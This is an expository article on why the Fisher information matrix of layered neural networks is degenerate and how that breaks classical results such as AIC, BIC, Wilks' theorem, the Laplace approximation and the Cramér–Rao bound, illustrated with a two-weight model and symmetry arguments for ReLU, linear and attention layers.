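# Why degenerate Fisher information undermines classical learning theory for overparameterised neural networks

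## What are Fisher information, overparameterisation and generalisation?

Fisher information measures how strongly a statistical model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. For a model with d parameters, it is a d-by-d matrix. Much of classical statistics, including its standard account of how well a fitted model predicts new data, uses the inverse or determinant of this matrix, and so requires that it have no zero eigenvalues. Neural networks with more than one layer generally do not meet this condition. Many are also overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than training examples, yet they generalise, meaning that they predict well on data they were not trained on. Researchers disagree about how much the zero eigenvalues have to do with this generalisation.

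### A network as a statistical model

A network with weights w turns an input x into an output f(x, w). Statisticians read that output as fixing a probability distribution p(y|x, w) over the possible answers y. In regression, this is usually a Gaussian with mean f(x, w) and variance 1. Its negative logarithm is ½(y − f(x, w))² plus a constant, so minimising it is equivalent to minimising the squared error. In classification, the network produces a score f_c for each class c, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(f_c) by the sum of these terms over all classes. The negative logarithm of the right class's probability is the cross-entropy loss. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) work through both cases in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. Training a network on either loss therefore means trying to make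 the training answers as probable as possible under the model.

Let q(y|x) be the true distribution of answers, and let the training set hold n independent examples (x_i, y_i). The training loss is the average negative log-likelihood over those examples:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i|x_i, w)

The population loss L(w) is the same average over the true distribution instead of the sample. Nobody can compute it exactly for real data, but examples held back from training give an estimate. It splits into two parts, L(w) = K(w) + S. Here S is the entropy of the answers given the inputs, a noise level that no model can get below, and K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model:

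K(w) = E[log q(y|x) − log p(y|x, w)]

K(w) is never negative, and it is zero only when the model with weights w is exactly right. In the Gaussian case with a true function f_0 and unit noise, it is half the mean squared distance between f(x, w) and f_0(x). The set of true parameters, W_0, contains every w with K(w) = 0, and the problem is realisable if W_0 is not empty. Problems with real data sets are very probably not realisable, and Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) caution in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the standard theory of singular models needs modification for them.

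Training yields a prediction, and the generalisation error is the divergence from the truth to that prediction, averaged over the training sets that chance might have supplied. For a single fitted ŵ this is the average of K(ŵ). A Bayesian does not pick one ŵ. She starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over weights, and multiplies it by the likelihood e^(−nL_n(w)) to get, after rescaling, the posterior. Her prediction averages p(y|x, w) over the posterior. The normalising integral gives the free energy:

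F_n = −log ∫ e^(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Watanabe (2022) shows in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that, for every n, the average rise in free energy from n to n + 1 examples exactly equals the average loss on a new example. This loss is the generalisation error plus S. The identity follows from taking logarithms and averages of the Bayesian prediction for the last example, which is the probability of all n + 1 examples divided by the probability of the first n.

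Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, use "generalization error" to mean the population loss itself, while other authors use it to mean the gap between L and L_n.

### The Fisher information matrix

The entry of the Fisher information matrix in row j and column k is

I(w)_jk = E[(∂ log p(y|x, w)/∂w_j) · (∂ log p(y|x, w)/∂w_k)]

where x comes from the true input distribution and y from the model's own distribution at w. For a regression network with one output and unit Gaussian noise, the derivative of the log-likelihood is (y − f) times the derivative of f. Since y − f has mean square 1, the noise drops out and the entry reduces to E[(∂f/∂w_j)(∂f/∂w_k)]. Only the gradients of the network remain.

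The eigenvalues measure how sensitive the model's distribution is to changes in w. A short step of length ε from w along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ produces a divergence of about ½με² between the old and new distributions. A step of 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.5 when μ = 100, which is a large change, but only about 0.00005 when μ = 0.01. If μ = 0, the divergence is zero to second order in ε, and data help little in locating w along that direction. *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models* (2026) claims that consistent estimation along such a direction is impossible. This is true whenever the parameters along that direction all give the same distribution, but not in general, as an example below shows.

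At a true parameter, I(w) is also the curvature of the loss. Suppose w_0 is in W_0. The model at w_0 is then the truth, and K(w) is the divergence between the model at w_0 and the model at w. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is the average of −∂² log p at w_0. The second derivative of log p has two pieces: the second derivative of p divided by p, and minus the product of first derivatives of log p. Averaged under p, the former integrates to the second derivative of total probability, which is always 1, and so vanishes. What is left is I(w_0). Close to w_0, with δ the displacement,

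K(w_0 + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀ I(w_0) δ

When every eigenvalue is positive this is a bowl with a single lowest point, the picture on which the classical theorems depend.

Away from W_0 the two matrices part company. For Gaussian regression, Murfet and colleagues write the Hessian of K as the gradient products above plus a further term, the average of f(x, w) − f_0(x) times the second derivatives of f. The extra term is zero when the model is right and can be anything when it is wrong. (Their I(w) averages over the true answers instead of the model's, which comes to the same thing on W_0 only.)

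### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and I(w) is invertible everywhere. Otherwise it is singular. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

A simple example is a model of a point on a circle at (cos w, sin w), observed with unit-variance Gaussian noise, where w runs from 0 to 4π. The Fisher information is 1 everywhere, but w and w + 2π describe the same point. The model is singular because it is not identifiable, meaning that the map from parameters to distributions is not one-to-one. This causes little trouble, because each duplicate is still a separate minimum of the expected loss, which curves upward around it.

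Now let y = w³ plus unit noise. Every w gives a different distribution, but I(w) = 9w⁴ is zero at w = 0, and K(w) = ½w⁶ has no quadratic part there. This is also the counterexample promised above, because the cube root of the sample mean converges to the true w = 0, though very slowly. With a million observations, the mean is off by about 0.001 and the estimate of w by about 0.1.

In neural networks, the two failures usually occur together. If W_0 contains a curve, the distribution is constant along it, so the derivative of log p in that direction is zero and I(w) has a zero eigenvalue there.

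Authors define regular and singular models differently. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use the definition given here. Watanabe defines regularity relative to the true distribution, requiring a single best parameter and a positive definite Hessian at that parameter. Under this definition, the cubic model is regular when the true w is 1 and singular when it is 0. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) applies the terms "regular" and "singular" to individual points in parameter space. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) counts regular models as singular and calls the non-regular ones "strictly singular".

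### A model with two weights

The smallest layered network has two layers with one weight each, a and b. It models y as abx plus unit Gaussian noise, where the inputs x have mean square 1. The output abx has derivative bx with respect to a and ax with respect to b, so the Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 for every a and b. In *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages*, da Silva, Adnan and colleagues (2026) derive the same matrix, up to a constant factor, for n given inputs and noise of any variance.

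The matrix has eigenvalue a² + b² along the direction (b, a) and eigenvalue zero along (a, −b). A small step along (a, −b) raises a and lowers b by the same percentage, which leaves the product ab unchanged to first order. Both eigenvalues are zero at the origin, so the matrix has rank 0 there and rank 1 everywhere else.

The shape of W_0 depends on the true slope. If the slope is 1, W_0 is the hyperbola ab = 1, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. K(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² is then flat along the hyperbola and rises on either side, more steeply at some points than at others. The positive eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and just over 16 at (4, ¼), although the network computes the same function at both points.

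If the true slope is 0, K(a, b) = ½a²b² and W_0 consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. Away from the origin, K again forms a trough along each axis. At the origin, K has no quadratic part in any direction, and along the diagonal a = b = t it grows only as ½t⁴. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses this function, without the ½, as a simple example of a singular loss. No change of coordinates turns the crossing into a bowl or a trough, and describing such points requires the learning coefficient λ instead of the parameter count.

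I(w) and the Hessian of K need separate names because they can differ. In this model with true slope 1, the Fisher matrix at the origin is zero, but the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The origin is therefore a saddle point of K, and gradient descent can leave it.

### More parameters than what?

"Overparameterised" has two meanings. Muta and Imaizumi use it for a model with more parameters than training examples, d > n. Other work uses it for a model with more parameters than the target function needs. A small experiment by Murfet and colleagues shows that a model can meet the second definition without meeting the first. They fit a network with five hidden units and 21 parameters to 1,000 examples, so d is far below n. However, some of their target functions come from a network with only three active units, which 13 parameters would be enough to describe. The two-weight model is a simpler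 example, since it uses two weights to represent one slope however many examples there are.

A model can also have more parameters than data without being singular. For example, an ordinary linear regression might have 1,000 independent inputs of mean square 1, all of which affect the output, and only 100 examples. Here d > n, but the Fisher matrix is the identity, so the model is regular.

The example can mislead, because anyone who computed the matrix from the 100 examples would find 900 zero eigenvalues. Replacing the true input distribution by the n observed inputs gives a sample matrix:

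I_n(w) = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i, w) ∇f(x_i, w)ᵀ

for one output and Gaussian noise. Each term has rank at most 1, and the sum has rank at most n. A classifier with C classes gets at most C − 1 from each example, because adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A network with 11 million weights, ten classes and 50,000 training images has a sample matrix of rank at most 450,000, and hence more than ten million zero eigenvalues, before anyone has looked at how its layers fit together.

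Adding data removes the zero eigenvalues caused by a shortage of data, but not those caused by the model. In the linear regression, all 900 will typically be gone once there are 1,000 examples. In the two-weight model, the sample matrix is the population matrix times the average of x_i², so away from the origin its rank is 1 whether there is one example or a million, provided at least one x_i is nonzero.

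The same caution applies to the Hessian of the training loss, which researchers often compute for trained networks. Kunstner and colleagues explain that this Hessian is I_n(w) plus a term that shrinks with the residuals, so the two are equal when the network fits its data perfectly. They also warn that "empirical Fisher" has two meanings. Statisticians tend to use it for I_n(w), but many machine-learning papers use it for a matrix computed with the training answers instead of answers drawn from the model. Under squared error, this second matrix is exactly zero once the network fits every example, however sensitive its outputs are to the parameters, because each gradient contains the factor y_i − f(x_i, w).

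### The puzzle of generalisation

Large networks trained on real labels predict new data well, although older theory predicts that a model with too many parameters will fit the noise in its training data and predict badly. These networks can fit noise, since they reach zero training error even on random labels. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can fit any labelling of n points with k coordinates each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, and practical networks have many more. At that size, bounds on the generalisation error that count parameters are uninformative. Engineers can often delete many of a trained network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, and Lau and colleagues take this as a sign that the parameter count measures the wrong thing. In November 2026 Muta and Imaizumi still described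 the mechanism behind good generalisation as an open problem. Murfet and colleagues trace both this puzzle and the failure of the classical approximations to the degenerate points of K(w). Levine is more cautious, writing that singular learning theory gives a precise answer for Bayesian prediction, but that whether its geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds is an open question.

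## Where does classical theory need an invertible Fisher matrix?

Most of the large-sample theory of fitted models follows from one approximation. Close to the true parameter, the log-likelihood of a large data set is nearly quadratic, and its curvature is n times the Fisher information matrix. Deriving the error of the best-fitting parameters, the standard tests and the usual penalties for model size from this approximation requires inverting the matrix, taking its determinant, or assuming that its rank is d. Classical bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, which measure how well a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels, do not use Fisher information.

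### The regularity conditions

Textbooks word the assumptions in different ways. Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, give five, which amount to the following:

- Only one parameter, w_0, gives the true distribution. Otherwise an estimate has no single point to converge to.
- w_0 lies inside the parameter space, so that an estimate can miss it in any direction. If a parameter cannot be negative and its true value is 0, about half of all samples leave the estimate stuck at 0, and its errors cannot be normal.
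- The range of possible observations does not depend on w, and log p has three well-behaved derivatives near w_0. This permits a Taylor expansion with a small remainder.
- I(w_0) is finite and positive definite, so that the expected log-likelihood curves downward from w_0 in every direction.
- The number of parameters d stays fixed while n grows, so that the uncertainty about every parameter goes to zero.

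The smoothness condition is stronger than necessary. Brazzale and Mameli describe a weaker condition due to Lucien Le Cam, called differentiability in quadratic mean. It involves only one derivative and still yields the quadratic expansion. The Laplace distribution satisfies this condition even though its density has a sharp peak.

The condition on d matters more for large networks. Brazzale and Mameli illustrate it with an example by Neyman and Scott, in which n pairs of normal observations share a variance σ² but each pair has its own unknown mean. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance converges to σ²/2, half the true value, because each mean is estimated from only two observations, however many pairs there are. The Fisher matrix in this example is invertible for every n.

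Theorems that let the number of parameters d grow with the sample size n usually limit how fast it can grow. According to *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025), the normal approximation to the posterior in a class of models that includes logistic regression needs d to grow more slowly than √n, and the limit differs between models. This condition is a growth rate, so it doesn't set a maximum d for a given n, but for scale, √n is about 224 when n is 50,000. A network with millions of weights and 50,000 training images would therefore lie outside the classical theory even if its Fisher matrix were invertible.

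### The quadratic expansion

Write a parameter near the truth as w_0 + h/√n, because estimation errors in a regular model turn out to have size 1/√n. Let I stand for I(w_0), and let u_n be the scaled sum of the log-likelihood gradients at the truth:

u_n = (1/√n) Σ_i ∇ log p(y_i|x_i, w_0)

The log-likelihood of the whole training set is −nL_n(w). A Taylor expansion of its rise from w_0 to w_0 + h/√n gives

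n[L_n(w_0) − L_n(w_0 + h/√n)] = hᵀu_n − ½ hᵀIh + remainder

When the model is true, each gradient in u_n has mean zero and covariance I, so by the central limit theorem u_n approaches a normal vector with the same mean and covariance. In the quadratic term, the sample average of the second derivatives converges to −I by the law of large numbers. The cubic term is a sum of n contributions of size (1/√n)³, so its total size is 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows.

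The same matrix thus sets both the random tilt of the log-likelihood and its curvature. If v is a direction with Iv = 0, the curvature along v is zero, and so is the tilt, since vᵀu_n has variance vᵀIv = 0. Both terms kept in the expansion are then zero along v for every data set, so the location of the peak in that direction depends on the terms that were dropped. This is why the classical arguments have no usable quadratic form to start from when the matrix is singular, as Drton and Plummer (2013) point out in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*.

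### The normal limit of the estimate

The maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ is the parameter with the lowest training loss. Setting the gradient of the expansion to zero gives Ih = u_n. Solving this equation is the step that inverts I:

√n(ŵ − w_0) ≈ I⁻¹u_n

The right-hand side has covariance I⁻¹ · I · I⁻¹ = I⁻¹, so ŵ is approximately normal around w_0 with covariance I⁻¹/n. Along an eigenvector of I with eigenvalue μ, the standard deviation of ŵ is 1/√(nμ). With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.01 when μ = 1 and 1 when μ = 0.0001. An error of 1 may well be too large for a local expansion to be accurate, so the normal approximation can fail at a given n even when every eigenvalue is positive.

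In the two-weight model with both true weights equal to 1, every entry of I is 1 and the two components of u_n are the same number s. Both rows of Ih = u_n then become h_a + h_b = s, so the data determine the sum of the two errors but not their difference.

The model y = cx plus unit Gaussian noise has a single slope c and contains the same distributions as the two-weight model. Its Fisher information is 1, and the estimate of c has variance of about 1/n. In the two-weight model, classical theory fails for the weights a and b, but their product ab, which determines the predictions, is as easy to estimate as c.

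### Likelihood ratios and the Akaike criterion

Putting h = I⁻¹u_n back into the expansion gives the amount by which ŵ fits the training data better than the truth does:

n[L_n(w_0) − L_n(ŵ)] ≈ ½ u_nᵀI⁻¹u_n

The likelihood ratio statistic W is twice this amount. Since I^(−1/2)u_n consists of d independent standard normal variables, W is the sum of their squares and follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. This is Wilks' theorem of 1938. To test a proposed value of w, a statistician computes W and rejects the value if W is improbably large. If the hypothesis fixes only k of the parameters, the distribution has k degrees of freedom. *Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods* (2019), a guide to using the theorem in physics, lists identifiability as one of five conditions to check first.

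The average of W is d, so ŵ beats the truth on the training set by d/(2n) per example. Its loss on new data comes from the bowl K(ŵ) ≈ ½(ŵ − w_0)ᵀI(ŵ − w_0), and substituting for ŵ turns this into u_nᵀI⁻¹u_n/(2n), the same random quantity. What the estimate gains on the training data it loses on new data:

E[L_n(ŵ)] ≈ S − d/(2n)

E[L(ŵ)] ≈ S + d/(2n)

Amari and Murata, in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, prove both formulas and call them a universal law, because they hold for any regular model whatever its structure. With 20 parameters and 1,000 examples, the training loss is on average 0.01 too low and the population loss 0.01 above the noise level. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion of 1974 corrects for the total gap of d/n. Conventionally multiplied by 2n, it is

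AIC = 2nL_n(ŵ) + 2d

and the model with the lowest value is the one with the best estimated prediction.

The parameter count d enters this derivation only through the average of u_nᵀI⁻¹u_n. This average is the trace of I⁻¹I, which is d because I⁻¹I is the d-by-d identity matrix. If I has no inverse, the derivation does not give d.

Maximum likelihood gives the two-weight model the same predictions as the one-slope model, so the correct gap on each side is 1/(2n), but the formula with d = 2 gives 1/n. W also has one degree of freedom, not two, so a test using the 5% cut-off for two degrees of freedom (5.99) would reject a true slope only about 1.4% of the time.

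Replacing d with the rank of I gives the correct gap when the true slope is 1, because the rank is 1 at every true parameter. When the true slope is 0, the correct gap is still 1/(2n), but the rank is 1 along the axes and 0 where they cross, so the formula gives different answers at different true parameters.

### Wrong models with an invertible Hessian

The same derivation works when the model is wrong. Suppose that no parameter gives the true distribution, but one parameter w\* has a lower population loss than any other. Let H be the Hessian of L at w\*, and C the covariance of the gradient of log p there. Both equal I in a correct model, but they generally differ in a wrong one, so H replaces I as the curvature and C replaces I as the covariance of the gradient. The estimate is then approximately normal around w\* with the sandwich covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n, and the gap between population and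 training loss becomes tr(H⁻¹C)/n. Takeuchi's 1976 criterion uses this trace where AIC uses d.

For example, an analyst might fit a linear regression with d independent inputs of mean square 1, assuming noise of variance 1 when the true variance is 4. Then H is the identity and C is four times the identity, so the gap is 4d/n. The analyst can correct for this gap by estimating H and C from the data, without knowing the true noise level.

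*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) describes Takeuchi's criterion as valid for wrong models if the usual regularity conditions hold. Similarly, Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the learning coefficient as d/2 if the best parameter is unique and H is positive definite, whether or not the model can represent the truth.

Like a degenerate I, a degenerate H makes the calculation impossible. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) avoids this by keeping only the Hessian eigenvalues of significant size. The result is finite, but the theory above does not determine the threshold for a significant eigenvalue.

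### The posterior and the free energy

Within a distance of order 1/√n from w_0, a continuous prior φ(w) that is positive there is nearly constant, so it cancels from the posterior. Completing the square in the expansion leaves a posterior density for h proportional to

exp(−½ (h − I⁻¹u_n)ᵀ I (h − I⁻¹u_n))

Under the regularity conditions, and if the posterior puts almost no weight far from w_0, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem says that the posterior for w approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate with covariance I⁻¹/n. The total variation distance between the two goes to zero as n grows, so Bayesian and classical error bars agree in large samples.

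If Iv = 0, the expression is constant along v, so it cannot be a normal density. The prior and the omitted higher-order terms then determine the width of the posterior in that direction. In the two-weight model with true slope 1, the posterior stays spread out along the hyperbola ab = 1 for any amount of data. In the cubic model y = w³ with true w = 0, the posterior does shrink, but at the rate n^(−1/6) instead of n^(−1/2).

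The free energy F_n needs the total mass under the same curve. Near ŵ, the loss nL_n(w) is about nL_n(ŵ) + ½n(w − ŵ)ᵀI(w − ŵ), and the Gaussian integral of the exponential of minus this is

e^(−nL_n(ŵ)) φ(ŵ) (2π/n)^(d/2) (det I)^(−1/2)

Taking minus the logarithm gives the Laplace approximation:

F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det I − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ)

Levine explains the second term by volume. The posterior occupies a ball of radius about 1/√n, which has prior volume of order n^(−d/2), so each parameter costs half a log n. Only the first two terms grow with n. Gideon Schwarz kept these and dropped the rest in 1978, which gives the Bayesian information criterion:

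BIC = 2nL_n(ŵ) + d log n

BIC penalises model size more heavily than AIC because it estimates the loss accumulated over the whole training set, while AIC estimates the loss on the next example. The two agree on the next example, since going from n to n + 1 examples raises BIC's penalty of (d/2) log n by about d/(2n), which is the generalisation error found above.

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues μ_j, so each one adds ½ log(nμ_j/2π) to the approximation. This term tends to minus infinity as μ_j goes to zero, but the true free energy F_n is always at least nL_n(ŵ), because ŵ maximises the likelihood and the prior integrates to 1. With a uniform prior on a unit cube, a direction's contribution is negative once μ_j falls below 2π/n, or about 0.006 for 1,000 examples. At that point the fitted Gaussian is wider than the parameter space. At a given sample size, the approximation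 therefore needs nμ_j to be large in every direction, not just a positive determinant.

Practitioners sometimes add a small number ε to every eigenvalue to make the determinant positive. The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* warns against this, arguing that the zero directions carry information about the model. Another reason to avoid this is that the estimate then depends on the choice of ε. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the estimate by 2.3 for each zero eigenvalue, or by 2.3 million for a million of them, even though the model and the data are unchanged. The penalty (d/2) log n also still counts all d parameters.

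The penalties in AIC and BIC depend on the model only through d, so they stay finite when the model is degenerate, which makes the error easier to miss. When Drton and Plummer fitted a three-parameter mixture to data from a single normal distribution, the penalty grew at about half the rate of the BIC penalty. They also note that in many singular problems BIC still picks the right model as n grows. Many other penalties would too, so this does not show that BIC approximates the free energy.

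### The Cramér–Rao bound and the pseudoinverse

The results so far describe particular procedures. The Cramér–Rao bound limits all unbiased estimators, meaning those whose average equals the true parameter whatever it is. For an unbiased estimator T built from n examples and any direction v,

Var(vᵀT) ≥ vᵀI⁻¹v/n

The proof starts from the fact that the average of T is w for every w. Differentiating this with respect to w shows that the covariance between T and the total gradient √n·u_n is the identity matrix. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, for any vector c,

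(vᵀc)² ≤ Var(vᵀT) · n cᵀIc

and the choice c = I⁻¹v yields the bound. If Iv = 0, choosing c = v instead makes the left side positive and the right side zero times the variance. No finite variance can satisfy that, so no unbiased estimator of w with finite variance exists. Li and Yeh (2011), in *An Interpretation of the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse of a Singular Fisher Information Matrix*, credit this theorem to Stoica and colleagues.

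Engineers often replace I⁻¹ with the pseudoinverse I⁺, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros unchanged. Li and Yeh study the resulting bound, motivated by a receiver that must estimate both a transmitted signal and the channel that distorted it. Doubling the signal and halving the channel's response gives the same data, just as doubling a and halving b does in the two-weight model. Engineers remove the ambiguity by fixing one element in advance. Li and Yeh prove that the trace of I⁺ is the smallest bound on total variance that any such constraint can achieve, provided that the constraint removes no more freedom than necessary.

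In the two-weight model at (1, 1), the pseudoinverse I⁺ has trace ½, so the bound on the total variance of the two weights is 1/(2n). Fixing a = 1 in advance raises the bound to 1/n, all of it from the variance of b. Requiring a = b instead attains 1/(2n).

The pseudoinverse also gives correct bounds for some quantities without any constraint. *Ultimate limit on learning non-Markovian behavior* (Riechers, 2023) shows that a generalised inverse of this kind bounds the variance of linear combinations of parameters that are orthogonal to the zero directions. To first order at (1, 1), the product ab is such a combination, and I⁺ gives it a bound of 1/n, the same as for the slope c.

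The pseudoinverse bound fails at the origin. Both I and I⁺ are zero there, so the bound on the variance of ab is zero, although no unbiased estimator of ab can have variance below about 1/n. *Taming singularities of the quantum Fisher information* (2021) cautions that the pseudoinverse can give an overly optimistic lower bound, and this is an extreme case. The pseudoinverse also depends on how one measures distance between parameters, as *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I* (2017) observes, so changing the units of a weight can change which constraint looks best.

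### Where each result uses the matrix

In this table H is the Hessian at the best parameter, which equals I when the model is correct.

| Result | Form in a regular model | What it uses | What fails when the matrix is degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal limit of the estimate | ŵ has covariance I⁻¹/n | I⁻¹ | Ih = u_n has no unique solution |
| Wilks' theorem | W is chi-square with d degrees of freedom | I⁻¹ and d | W need not be a sum of d squared normal variables |
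| AIC | Gap of d/n between population and training loss | tr(I⁻¹I) = d | I⁻¹ does not exist, so the trace does not give d |
| Takeuchi's criterion | Gap of tr(H⁻¹C)/n | H⁻¹ | H⁻¹ does not exist |
| Bernstein–von Mises theorem | Posterior is normal with covariance I⁻¹/n | I⁻¹ | The limiting density is flat in some direction and has no finite integral |
| Laplace approximation | F_n includes ½ log det I | det I | log det I is minus infinity |
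| BIC | Penalty of (d/2) log n in F_n | d, through the volume n^(−d/2) | The posterior does not shrink as 1/√n in all d directions |
| Cramér–Rao bound | Covariance of at least I⁻¹/n | I⁻¹ | No unbiased estimator of w has finite variance |

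## Why do layered networks have a degenerate Fisher matrix?

Watanabe states in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) that models with hierarchical structure or hidden variables are in general singular. In a neural network, this happens because the weights of one layer affect the output only through the layers after it.

For a regression network with one output, vᵀI(w)v is the mean square of Σ_j v_j ∂f/∂w_j over the inputs. So I(w) has a zero eigenvalue exactly when some linear combination of the derivatives, with coefficients not all zero, is zero for almost every input. In linear regression the derivatives are the inputs themselves, so whether this happens doesn't depend on the weights, but in a network it does. A hidden unit with incoming weights α, bias β and outgoing weight γ adds γφ(z) to the output, where z = α·x + β and φ is a fixed nonlinear activation function.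 The derivative of the output is φ(z) with respect to γ, γφ′(z) with respect to β, and γφ′(z)x_k with respect to the k-th incoming weight. If γ = 0, every derivative with respect to α and β is zero, so I(w) has a zero eigenvalue for each of these parameters.

A model is singular even if its Fisher matrix is degenerate at only a few weight settings. In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), for which φ(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the matrix is degenerate at practically every setting. But in networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, it is degenerate only at settings where fewer units could compute the same function.

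### Continuous symmetries

If the weights can move along a smooth curve without changing the output for any input, the derivative of f along the curve is zero, so the curve's direction is a null direction of I(w). Some architectures have such a curve through every weight setting.

ReLU networks have a scaling symmetry for each hidden unit. Since ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z) for any positive s, multiplying α and β by s and dividing γ by s leaves the network's output unchanged. Differentiating the rescaled parameters with respect to s at s = 1 gives the null direction (α, β, −γ). In the two-weight model, this is (a, −b).

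Murfet and colleagues turn this into a proof that ReLU networks of any depth are singular. Take any hidden unit, and let γ_i be its weight into unit i of the next layer and g_i the derivative of the network's output with respect to that unit's total input. Let H(z) be 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. The proof compares two sums:

- Multiply each incoming weight and the bias by the derivative of f with respect to it, and add up. Because the unit's total input is z, the result is Σ_i g_i γ_i H(z) z.
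- Do the same for the outgoing weights. The result is Σ_i g_i γ_i ReLU(z).

Since ReLU(z) = H(z)z, the two sums are equal for every input that puts no unit exactly at its kink. This gives a linear relation among the derivatives, and hence a zero eigenvalue of I(w), wherever at least one hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight or bias. At a true parameter the Hessian of K equals I(w), so it is also degenerate. The Laplace approximation is therefore invalid at every true parameter of a ReLU network, unless all these weights and biases are zero.

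Rescaling makes only a small share of the Fisher eigenvalues zero. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs and ten outputs has 669,706 parameters and 1,024 hidden units, so the share is about 0.15%. Murfet and colleagues note that the learning coefficient they estimate for a small ReLU network is much lower than this symmetry alone would suggest.

Linear layers have a larger symmetry. Suppose a layer A passes r numbers to a layer B with no nonlinearity in between, so the output is BAx. For any invertible r-by-r matrix M, replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. Since M has r² entries, there are r² null directions from this symmetry, provided A or B has rank r. With ten inputs, r = 3 and ten outputs, there are 60 weights and 9 null directions, so I(w) has rank 51 if the inputs are not redundant. If A and B both have rank 1, the rank of I(w) falls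 to 19.

The proportion of zero eigenvalues rises with depth. A linear network with L square layers of width r has r²L weights, but its function depends only on the r² entries of the product of its weight matrices, so with four layers, at least three quarters of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues are zero.

Attention, the mechanism that mixes information between tokens in a transformer, contains a product of this kind. The score between tokens i and j is x_iᵀW_QW_Kx_j, where x_i and x_j are vectors representing the tokens and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, point out that replacing W_Q with W_QM and W_K with M⁻¹W_K, for any invertible r × r matrix M, leaves every score unchanged. This symmetry gives an attention head of width r = 64 a total of 64²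 = 4,096 null directions, whatever the data.

The Hessian of the loss need not have these zeros away from critical points. The loss is constant along each symmetry curve, but the curve usually bends, so a straight step along its tangent leaves it. If the gradient is not zero, this changes the loss at second order.

### Permutations and sign flips

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with all their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 100 units has 100!, or about 10^158, such arrangements. This breaks identifiability, but it doesn't by itself make the Fisher matrix degenerate, because a swap is a discrete jump and gives no continuous path to differentiate along. At the rearranged weights, the Fisher matrix has its rows and columns reordered, which leaves its eigenvalues and rank unchanged. The same holds for sign flips in tanh networks, where reversing the signs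 of α, β and γ has no effect because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). As in the model of a point on a circle, the equivalent weight settings are separate points with the same local geometry.

The exception is when two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, so swapping them leaves the weights unchanged. If one unit's weights move by ε in some direction and the other's by −ε, swapping the units reverses the sign of ε without changing the function. The output is therefore an even function of ε, so its derivative at ε = 0 is zero, and every such direction is a null direction of the Fisher matrix.

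For the same reason, gradient descent cannot separate exactly identical units. Ziyin and colleagues trained a small network on data from another network, starting from weights so small that its hidden units were nearly identical. The loss fell fastest when pairs of units moved apart, and plateaued in between. They also cite work showing that weight decay, which penalises large weights, and strong noise from small training batches both favour symmetric weight settings. Random initial weights have probability zero of being exactly symmetric, but training may still bring them close to symmetry.

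### Smaller networks inside larger ones

For one hidden layer of sigmoid units, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), it is known exactly when the Fisher matrix is degenerate. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, proves that this happens if and only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- some unit has zero outgoing weights;
- some unit has zero incoming weights;
- two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

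In each case a network with one fewer unit could compute the same function. The theorem assumes that the input density is continuous and positive everywhere. Each condition makes the derivatives linearly dependent. To prove the converse, Fukumizu restricts the inputs to a line and extends the sigmoid to complex numbers, where it goes to infinity at odd multiples of πi. If no unit is redundant, different units go to infinity at different points, so their derivatives cannot cancel each other.

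*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) describes the sets of weights at which a tanh network with one redundant unit computes a given function. The table compares the dimensions of these sets with the number of null directions for a network with ten inputs, one output and no other redundancy.

| Redundancy | Null directions | Dimension of the set with the same function |
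|---|---|---|
| A unit has γ = 0 | 11: its incoming weights and bias | 11 |
| A unit has α = 0, so its output is constant | 2: trade-offs between β, γ and the output bias | 2 |
| Two units have the same α and β | 12: one for the outgoing weights and 11 for the incoming weights and biases | 1 |

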